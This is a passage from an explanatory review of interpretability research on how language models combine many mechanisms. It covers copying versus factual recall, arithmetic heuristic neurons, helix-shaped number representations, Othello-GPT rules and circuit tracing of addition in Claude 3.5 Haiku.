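| 9 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | false |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | false |

(The paper attaches the −1.5 to "false", but then "true" would win for every number.)

A model could instead memorise the multiples of 6 and raise the logit of "true" when the input is one of them. It would give the same answers as the additive model on the numbers it had memorised, but damage would affect the two models differently. Removing the additive model's test for 3 lowers the logit of "true" to −0.5 for every multiple of 6, so the model gets all of them wrong, while removing the memorising model's entry for 12 affects only its answer for 12, which becomes wrong.

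A lead of 0.5 gives "true" a probability of only 62% on the number 6. If all the contributions were ten times larger, the probability would be over 99%. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models learn additive solutions partly because the softmax exaggerates differences between logits in this way. A part can then give some support to wrong answers with little effect on the final probabilities, as long as the right answer's total is clearly the highest. They also speculate that a model can combine several shallow circuits more easily than it can build one long chain of steps. Neither idea explains how training arrives at such a solution.

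The logits in the table would be the same if each test added 0.5 when a number passed and subtracted 0.5 when it failed, with a bias of −0.5. In that version, the two tests reinforce each other on 6 but push the logit in opposite directions on 8. The same mechanisms can therefore be "additive" on one input and "competing" on another.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that language models use three mechanisms at once to retrieve an item from a prompt. In one of their examples, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and must then say what Tim loves. The positional mechanism finds "tea" as the item in the fourth pair. The lexical mechanism looks for the item that goes with "Tim". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which the model retrieved in an earlier step.

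On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to "tea". To separate them, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt that paired the names and foods differently and asked about Ann. The position then indicated "jam", the name "ale" and the pointer "pie".

The balance also depended on the input. In lists of twenty groups, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's outputs in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. The researchers approximated the output probabilities of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with a weighted sum of three terms, one per mechanism. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sum's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the actual probabilities. A formula based on position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability.

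The three contributions partly depended on one another. For example, when the lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicated nearby items, the reflexive one suppressed the lexical one. A sum can thus predict a model's output well even when its terms influence one another. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### Copying against recall

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that set two mechanisms against each other, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recall from memory favours "Apple", while copying from the text favours "Google". They ran 10,000 of these prompts on each of two models, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and Pythia-6.9B (6.9 billion). Copying usually had the stronger effect, with the true answer favoured over the copied one in only 4% of cases in GPT-2 and 30%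 in Pythia.

Direct logit attribution showed that attention heads in the later layers were mainly responsible for the competition between "Google" and "Apple". In GPT-2, several heads raised the logit of "Google" relative to "Apple". Two others, labelled L10H7 and L11H10 for their layer and position, accounted for about 70% of the total effect in favor of "Apple". These two heads attended to "Google", like the heads that copied it, and lowered its logit, rather than retrieving "Apple" from the word "iPhone".

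Removing both heads cut GPT-2's share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia also brought its share to about 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that each model got right without the false statement, but GPT-2 did so for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main results held on a corrected set. They carried over less well to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt ended with a question about who developed the iPhone, instead of repeating the false sentence, GPT-2 gave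 the true answer in almost 50% of cases without any intervention.

It was still unclear what the heads that favour the fact do. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the false statement in the prompt with a true one, such as that Apple developed the iPhone. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should do no harm here. But when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by ten, GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. The heads apparently suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. Much of the competition is therefore between copying and the suppression of copying, which is not itself factual recall.

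Some true answers could be given without recall because the subject already contained them, as in product names like "Nintendo DS Lite". This was the case in 62.3% of GPT-2's prompts. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others.

Campregher and colleagues also found a head in Pythia that favoured the copied word in prompts about places and the true word in prompts about languages. Its average effect across all prompts was close to zero, so an analyst who looked only at averages would have ignored it.

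### Counting mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a language model a "motley mix of mechanisms". They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Their small-scale example is the modular-addition network, which performs five separate calculations, each at a different frequency. Zhong and colleagues described the circles in their own modular-addition networks as imperfect copies of one algorithm. These descriptions are compatible, but Beckmann and Queloz count five mechanisms where Zhong and colleagues would count one.

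Counting mechanisms requires a criterion for when two of them are distinct. If a model has memorised the multiples of 6 up to 6,000, one could describe it as having a thousand small rules or a single lookup table.

One natural rule is that two mechanisms are distinct if a researcher can remove either one and leave the other working. Under this rule, the table contains a thousand mechanisms, because deleting the entry for 12 does not affect the entry for 18. That count is odd, because understanding the table does not take a thousand explanations.

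Counting mechanisms by whether they can be removed can also give too low a count. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that make two separate contributions, one from the subject's name in the prompt and one from the words that specify which fact is wanted. Removing such a head removes both contributions, so they count as one mechanism unless the researcher can separate them within the head. Backups cause a further problem, because removing a mechanism changes what its backup does.

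Alternatively, one can compare effects on the logits, as Chughtai and colleagues do when they require additive parts to be qualitatively different. All thousand entries in the table raise "true", so they now count as one mechanism, which seems right. But a table of capital cities could work in the same way and would count as nearly 200 mechanisms, because each entry would raise a different city.

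This criterion has trouble even with the divisibility example. The test for 2 and the test for 3 both add 1 to "true" and nothing to "false", so their effects on the logits are identical for the number 6. They differ only in which other numbers trigger them, such as 8 for the test for 2 and 9 for the test for 3. If that difference is enough to make them two mechanisms, then the entries for 12 and 18 are also two mechanisms, and the table again counts as a thousand mechanisms.

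In real models too, the number of mechanisms depends on the criterion used to count them, so a claim about that number means little without the criterion. For factual recall, Chughtai and colleagues list four mechanisms (three types of attention head and the MLP layers) but find only two clusters of effects on the logits, one related to the subject and the other to the kind of answer the prompt calls for.

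Beckmann and Queloz are more concerned with the quality of the mechanisms than with their number. In their view, a model that has learned a compact procedure behind many facts has a kind of understanding that a memorised list does not provide. But a good mechanism may not determine the model's answer. They cite experiments on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible.

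They conclude that even broad success on a task cannot show whether a model relies on unifying principles or many shallow heuristics, and that this undermines trust in the model. They acknowledge that people also use shortcuts but argue that people can override them, while language models seem to lack the central control to do so. Their contrast between people and models depends heavily on this last claim, which they state tentatively.

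For anyone trying to reconstruct a model, the length of the explanation matters more than the number of mechanisms. One line can describe a table of a thousand multiples because the entries follow a rule. No rule connects countries to their capitals, so an analyst could explain in a sentence how a table of capitals works but would need every entry to predict the model's answers.

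## Arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics

Unlike the modular-addition networks, a language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums occur in its training text. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that such a model combines many heuristics, simple rules that each favour some answers over others, rather than learning a general procedure such as column addition or memorising the sums it has seen. In their account, the model gives the right answer because that answer receives the most total support from the heuristics.

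They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens, such as "226 - 68 =". Both numbers in the prompt were between 0 and 300, and the answer had to fit into one token, so the model had to produce it in a single pass. Division answers were rounded down, so 45 ÷ 4 was 11. Llama3-8B answered 97% of the additions correctly, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. The older models did much worse, with Pythia answering only 4% of the subtractions correctly.

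### Where the calculation happens

The researchers began with activation patching. They ran Llama3-8B on "226 - 68 =" but replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer, at one token position, with its output on a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They scored the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1,$$

where $r$ is the right answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other prompt (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose that 158 falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.003. Both fractions then equal 3, so the score is 2. The formula measures relative changes, so a part can score highly even if 38 remains very unlikely.

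Only a few attention heads mattered. Three of them served all four operations, copying information about the first number, the second number and the operator, respectively, to the final position, the equals sign. The first MLP layer had already added detail to each number separately, with neurons that responded to properties such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then worked on the combined information.

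Six heads and the MLP layers were enough for addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads and still had the lowest faithfulness, 0.90, compared with an average of 0.96 across the four operations.

To find where the answer first appears, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the model's activations at one layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the final position and from layer 16 onwards. The patching results indicated the same position and layers, so the MLP layers from 16 onwards evidently wrote the answer.

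### Neurons that follow simple rules

Each of these layers has about 14,000 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched them one at a time and found that most made hardly any difference. When they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5%, and set the others in these layers to their average activations, the circuit remained highly faithful. That left 3,200 neurons per operation, spread over 16 layers.

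The paper states that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, but its data suggest a smaller share. The figure appears to come from comparing operations in pairs. On average, the neurons that two operations shared made up 54% of all the neurons that either one used. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap share about 2,240, or 70% of each set, so at most about 30% of an operation's neurons can be unique to it. The operations still differ enough to justify analysing them separately, as the researchers did.

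The researchers mapped each neuron's activation for every pair of operands, and many of the maps showed recognisable stripes, bands or grids. They also calculated which numbers the neuron's output vector favoured. Some neurons responded to operand pairs with a certain kind of result and raised the logits of those results. The paper calls these direct heuristics. Other neurons responded to only one operand, and their output seemed to supply information for later layers. The paper calls these indirect heuristics.

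The researchers sorted the patterns into five types:

- Range: a number lies within an interval, such as a result between 150 and 180.
- Remainder: a number leaves a certain remainder, such as an operand that leaves 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit pattern: a number has certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Identical operands: the two operands are equal. In subtraction, a neuron of this type can raise the logit of 0.
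- Multiple results: the neuron raises two to four unrelated answers. This type applies only to division.

The first three types can concern either an operand or the result. A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. If a rule covered $k$ prompts, the program took the $k$ prompts that activated the neuron most and counted how many the rule covered. For direct heuristics, it first multiplied the neuron's activation by the logit its output vector gave to the right answer. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and a neuron could match several rules. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one named type of heuristic.

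### How the rules single out 158

One real neuron, in layer 24, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Another responds to subtractions whose result ends in 8. Both support 158 as the answer to "226 - 68 =", but they support 168 and 178 equally. The table adds two invented rules, one for even results and one for results between 130 and 160.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Even | 130 to 160 | Rules satisfied |
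|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 156 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 148 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules. If each rule added one logit, the softmax over the numbers from 0 to 999 would give 158 a probability of only 2%, because more than 500 other numbers satisfy at least one rule. If each rule added five logits, the probability would be 94%. The model can give 158 such a lead by adding small contributions from many neurons. This mechanism is additive, like the one for divisibility by 6, but it involves many more rules, and none of them is essential.

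### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by ablation. In the first experiment, they set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it did not. Before the ablation, the model answered about 95% of such prompts correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts to which the heuristic applied, and usually by less on the others.

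The researchers give two reasons why the drop is smaller than one might expect if the model depends on these neurons. First, some neurons fail to respond to prompts that their rule covers, so removing them changes nothing there. For instance, a neuron for even first operands might not activate on "226 - 68 =". Second, several heuristics contribute to the answer to each prompt. In the invented example with five logits per rule, removing the rule for even numbers lowers the probability of 158 only from 94% to 91%, because every number that ends in 8 is even. Removing the rule for a final 8 lowers it much further, because 158 is then tied with 150, 152, 154, 156 and 160.

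The second experiment therefore removed several heuristics at once. For each prompt, the researchers listed the heuristics that applied to its operands and correct answer, then ablated the neurons that best matched them. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The difference appeared in all four models and was largest in the two Llama models.

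This is good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for a particular question, but weaker evidence that the neurons are independent rules, because the selection used the correct answer. The matching procedure for direct heuristics tends to select neurons that raise the logit of the right result. Removing neurons that support 158 would make the model less likely to answer 158 even if they were all parts of one organised calculation.

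The account also explains the model's mistakes only in outline. The researchers compared 50 questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, expecting that fewer heuristics might apply to the second group. The questions it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower. The rules are present but sometimes give the correct answer too little support. A full reconstruction should let someone predict which questions the model will miss and what it will answer instead, and this average difference is too small for that.

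### How the heuristics develop

A model might learn one method and later replace it with another, as the modular-addition network replaced memorised answers with rotations. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well by the paper's standard, to the final step, 143,000.

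The heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, some neurons already followed the same rule as in the finished model, and more did as training continued. On average, these neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution to performance at each stage. The other heuristic neurons followed rules that later disappeared. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so Nikankin and colleagues think it unlikely that the model used a separate algorithm earlier in training. However, the comparison does not cover the first 23,000 steps, and even the finished Pythia answered only 30% of additions correctly.

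### What a label explains

The researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking at the maps, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on a model. The 60% threshold was also a compromise, set by inspecting false matches, and it is easier to reach by chance for some rules than for others. Of the 45,451 possible subtractions with operands from 0 to 300 and no negative result, 4,216 have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron that responded at random would have an overlap of about 9% with this rule, so 60% is strong evidence of a real preference. But about half of all subtractions have an even first operand, so a random neuron would have an overlap of about 50% with that rule, and a slight preference for even numbers would be enough to pass.

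The remaining 9% of neurons, nearly 300 per operation, matched no rule. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in some of these neurons' maps, although patching had shown that the neurons affected the model's answers.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the neurons keep their roles when the same calculation appears in a different form. They gave three Llama models arithmetic problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Many of the most influential neurons were the same in all three forms. Llama-3-8B sometimes failed a problem in one form but solved it in another. In these cases, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random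 neurons corrected almost none.

The model therefore seems to use the same mechanism for all three forms. But these neurons are in the layers that write the answer, and their activations from a successful run may already contain the finished answer, so the repair does not show how the model calculated it.

The labels were less stable than the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, only 54% of the shared addition neurons had the same set of labels in all three forms, compared with 20% to 25% for the other operations. The sets usually overlapped, with an average similarity of 0.75 between two forms on a scale from 0 to 1. A neuron's label is evidently a useful but incomplete description of what the neuron responds to.

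Nikankin and colleagues built their circuits from prompts that the model answered correctly, so their account of subtraction in Pythia covers the 4% of subtractions it got right and explains little about the other 96%.

### Rules for single digits

Adding in columns requires separate digits, but all the models in the study treat a number such as 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one token per digit might work differently.

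Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found signs of digit-by-digit calculation even in models that represent whole numbers as single tokens. In Llama 3 8B, they identified groups of neurons whose activations depended on the units, tens or hundreds digits of the operands. They then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The expected answer was 573, with only the last digit changed. Across 200 such pairs of additions, the model gave the expected answer in 51% of cases when they replaced the units group's activations, 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. None of these additions involved carrying.

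Some heuristics may therefore be parts of a more orderly method. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The units digit determines whether a result is even, and the hundreds digit determines whether it is in the 900s. They looked at only a small sample of neurons and present the idea as a hypothesis. Other researchers have proposed that language models represent numbers as waves or helices. Nikankin and colleagues discuss only the waves and regard them as one part of a more complex mechanism.

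Gemma 2 9B has one token per digit, so it has to produce only the first digit of the answer in its first pass and can leave the others for later. In additions and subtractions with three-digit answers, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller and shorter-lived group for the tens, and none for the units. The tens group may check whether to carry.

Looking only one digit ahead sometimes fails. In 148 + 253 = 401, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so the units, two places away, determine whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that the models it tested fail where such carries run through several places, regardless of how they divide numbers into tokens, so single-digit tokens alone evidently do not lead a model to the school method.

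### Multiplication from the outside in

Deng, Li and colleagues studied how models learn long multiplication in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024). They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of numbers with three to five digits, using between 6,480 and 64,800 examples. They put spaces between the digits, which made each digit a separate token.

Both models soon wrote the first and last digits correctly more than 95% of the time. On the longer problems, accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. This U-shaped pattern is surprising if one expects the model to work from right to left and accumulate errors as it carries.

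Deng and colleagues explain the pattern by shortcuts that use only some of the input digits. They measured how well a shortcut worked by setting all the other digits to zero, multiplying the resulting numbers, and checking how often the product had the right digit in a given place. The last digits of the inputs are always enough to find the last digit of the product. In 48 × 39 = 1872, for example, the final 2 comes from 8 × 9 = 72. The first digits often show roughly how the answer begins, but they don't always give the exact digit. For example, 93 × 47 is 4371, while 90 × 40 is 3600.

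The 7 in 1872 is harder to compute because no pair of input digits determines it. It is the last digit of 67, the sum of 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried from 72. When Deng and colleagues calculated the best shortcuts that use only a few input digits, the quality of these shortcuts was also high at both ends of the answer and low in the middle. They infer that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and turn to combinations of more digits when the simple shortcuts no longer reduce the error.

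In another test, the correct answer was always four times the true product, so 13 × 10 equaled 520. The models' accuracy differed from their accuracy on ordinary multiplication by less than two percentage points. Taking the product modulo 10, which leaves only ten possible answers, raised accuracy by 19 points in Gemma and 11 in Llama. Difficulty seemed to depend on how varied the answers were, and hardly at all on the extra multiplication by four.

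Deng and colleagues infer the shortcuts from the models' answers, without examining neurons, so another explanation remains possible. The middle digits of a product combine the most terms and carries, so a model that followed the school method with occasional errors would also do worst there. The close fit between shortcut quality and accuracy supports their account, but it doesn't rule out a faulty version of the general algorithm.

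### The same finding in a board game

Researchers have found a similar collection of rules in Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. On each move, a player must trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of their own, and the trapped pieces then change sides. The model is given only the list of moves so far, so it has to work out the board position to predict which moves are legal.

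An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found rules for both steps. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule fails in some positions, and later layers correct the errors. For the second step, 1,036 patterns of pieces can each make a particular move legal, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. The report does not rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm, but describes this as unlikely.

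Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average. But removing one in the last layer raised it by 15%, so the neurons there must lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suggest that they help spread the probability evenly, since the model learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, replaced neurons with explicit rules. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they substituted the trees' predictions for the activations of neurons above this threshold, the model still predicted legal moves accurately,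 whereas substituting the neurons' average activations made it much worse. This is a stronger test than ablation alone because it checks whether the rules can replace the neurons.

The rules were still incomplete. For each of the 48 squares outside the centre, Singh and colleagues removed the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. The move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The removal mainly affected the intended pattern, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so Singh and colleagues conclude that they were missing other mechanisms.

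In a comment on the 2024 report, one reader questioned the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also checks one square and direction after another. If a transformer ran all these checks at once, in separate neurons, they would look like unrelated rules even though a few lines of code can specify them all. The reader proposed counting such a collection as an algorithm if a short description can generate it.

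The 1,036 Othello patterns pass this test because they all follow from one rule of the game. The arithmetic heuristics may pass it in part, if many of them turn out to be calculations on single digits. But a rule about digits would not explain why a neuron in Llama3-8B responds to results from 150 to 180 rather than some other range.

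## Evidence for more general algorithms in language-model arithmetic

A neuron that favours even answers and one that favours answers ending in 8 would be closely related if the model placed numbers on circles, as the modular-addition networks do. All even numbers share one point on a circle where a full turn takes two steps, and all numbers ending in 8 share one point on a circle where it takes ten. Many heuristics could then follow from this one way of representing numbers.

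In 2024, Zhou, Fu and colleagues found such circles in a copy of GPT-2 XL further trained on addition, as periodic patterns called Fourier features. According to *Close enough?* (2026), they found that the MLP layers used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers used fast waves to work out remainders.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to trace the whole route from these waves to the answer. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. (Pythia had done much worse in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used larger numbers and gave no instruction in the prompt.)

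In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, the vector for a number moved along a nearly straight line as the number grew. It also went round circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Circling while moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the vector for a number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right),$$

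where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The brackets contain nine functions, the number itself plus a cosine and a sine for each period, while the real vector has 4,096 entries.

As in the modular-addition networks, positions on each circle add up. For 36 + 59, in fractions of a turn, this gives:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
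| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are near 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching the fitted version into the model. In a sum such as 20 + 59, they replaced the vector for 20 with helix(36). At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector, 6.13 for a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. When they fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, patching it in had no effect. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

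This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition. The general-purpose compression worked better than the helix for rounded-down division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the vectors must also contain other information about numbers.

Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the equals sign, where the calculation takes place. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, the nine-function helix for $a+b$ reproduced the effect of the activations better than a 27-dimensional compression did.

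Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name that goes beyond their evidence. They suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they could not find that step in the model. The Pizza networks also produce waves in $a+b$, without using those identities.

They also wrote a formula for the input to each of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, using waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and set every other neuron to its average, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Each formula has 27 fitted numbers, or about 124,000 in total. The helix is simple, but this account of how GPT-J uses it is far longer and less accurate than the five-weight formula for modular addition.

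The helix does help explain the model's mistakes. When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, the answer was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. If the four circles had equal weight and each scored candidates by a cosine, the correct answer in the example above, 95, would score 4. The candidates 85 and 105 would score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the slowest circle, while 94 would score 1.12. Errors of minus ten were no more common when the units digits added up to more than ten, which is evidence against the seemingly more obvious explanation that the model fails to carry.

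### How Llama adds months

The helix for the sum fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark thought Llama probably used a modified algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how the same model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama adds 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could rotate August by six steps.

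The researchers used optimisation to find a few directions in the residual stream that held the result, so that swapping them between prompts swapped the answers. They then copied the result of a month question into an addition prompt. After "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6) and never answered with a month. It gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, for more than 60% of all the month questions. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers. Even when Llama had named the wrong month, the copied result gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors must arise when it converts the sum to a month.

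The addition depended heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a vector in the plane of its group's circle, and the vectors in a group sum to one that points to the answer's position. Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two shifted probability towards neighbouring answers.

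Each neuron in Llama, unlike those in GPT-J, multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responded to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the number of steps to add. The identities for adding angles require this kind of multiplication, so these neurons are a plausible place to look for the step missing from the GPT-J account. Feucht and colleagues suggest only that the arrangement helps the layer combine two inputs, and they did not analyse how Llama turns 14 into February.

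Fourier features may matter less in some newer models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (*Beyond the Readout*, 2026) found 22 directions in Gemma 4 12B that they could use to swap one arithmetic answer for another. The 11 that best matched Fourier waves recovered only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all language models develop Fourier structure, but that a simple linear probe can use it to separate the remainders in only some of them. A peak at period 10 in a model's activations therefore does not establish that later layers can read the last digit.

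### Circuit tracing

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from a hypothesis about how the model represents numbers. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used a method that does not assume any particular form of representation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works:

1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. It consists of millions of features. Each reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token, which tends to make the active ones easier to interpret.
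2. They substitute these features for the MLP layers. For the prompt under study, they add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the original, and they hold the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream at their original values. The result reproduces the model's output exactly.
3. They draw a graph of how the active features influence one another. With everything else fixed, a feature's influence on a later one is its activation times a constant weight. A feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3, and the later feature's total input is the sum of such contributions.
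4. They remove the less influential features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

The approximation is far from complete. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. In an 18-layer test model the error was 11.5%, but without the error terms, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was very confident. Adding the error terms for a given prompt makes the substitute match the original on that prompt, but the terms don't explain anything.

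Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, their published accounts covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

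### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition was one of the successes. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths that ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. Its features responded to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and then for sums ending in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between them. The nearest to 92 is 95. (The more detailed graph in Ameisen and colleagues' paper has a third path of intermediate precision.)

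The researchers call the features for combinations such as 6 + 9 a lookup table. Without this intermediate step, a feature could not detect a sum correctly. Suppose a feature receives separate inputs for each number and should fire only when the numbers add up to 5. Let $f(1)$ be its input when the first number is 1, and $g(4)$ its input when the second is 4. For the feature to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both $f(1)+g(4)$ and $f(2)+g(3)$ must exceed its threshold. The same four terms also make up $f(1)+g(3)$ and $f(2)+g(4)$, so at least one of these must exceed the threshold too, and the feature would wrongly fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

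Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of selected features in Haiku. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but it produced 91. The experiment supports the claim that size and last digit are computed separately more strongly than it supports any detailed prediction about the digit.

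*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a further reason for caution. In a toy model with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single-step contributions, and the penalty on active features encouraged them to do so. Such a distortion would create structures like parallel paths. Ameisen and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself, so the two paths are probably real, but the number of steps within each is less certain.

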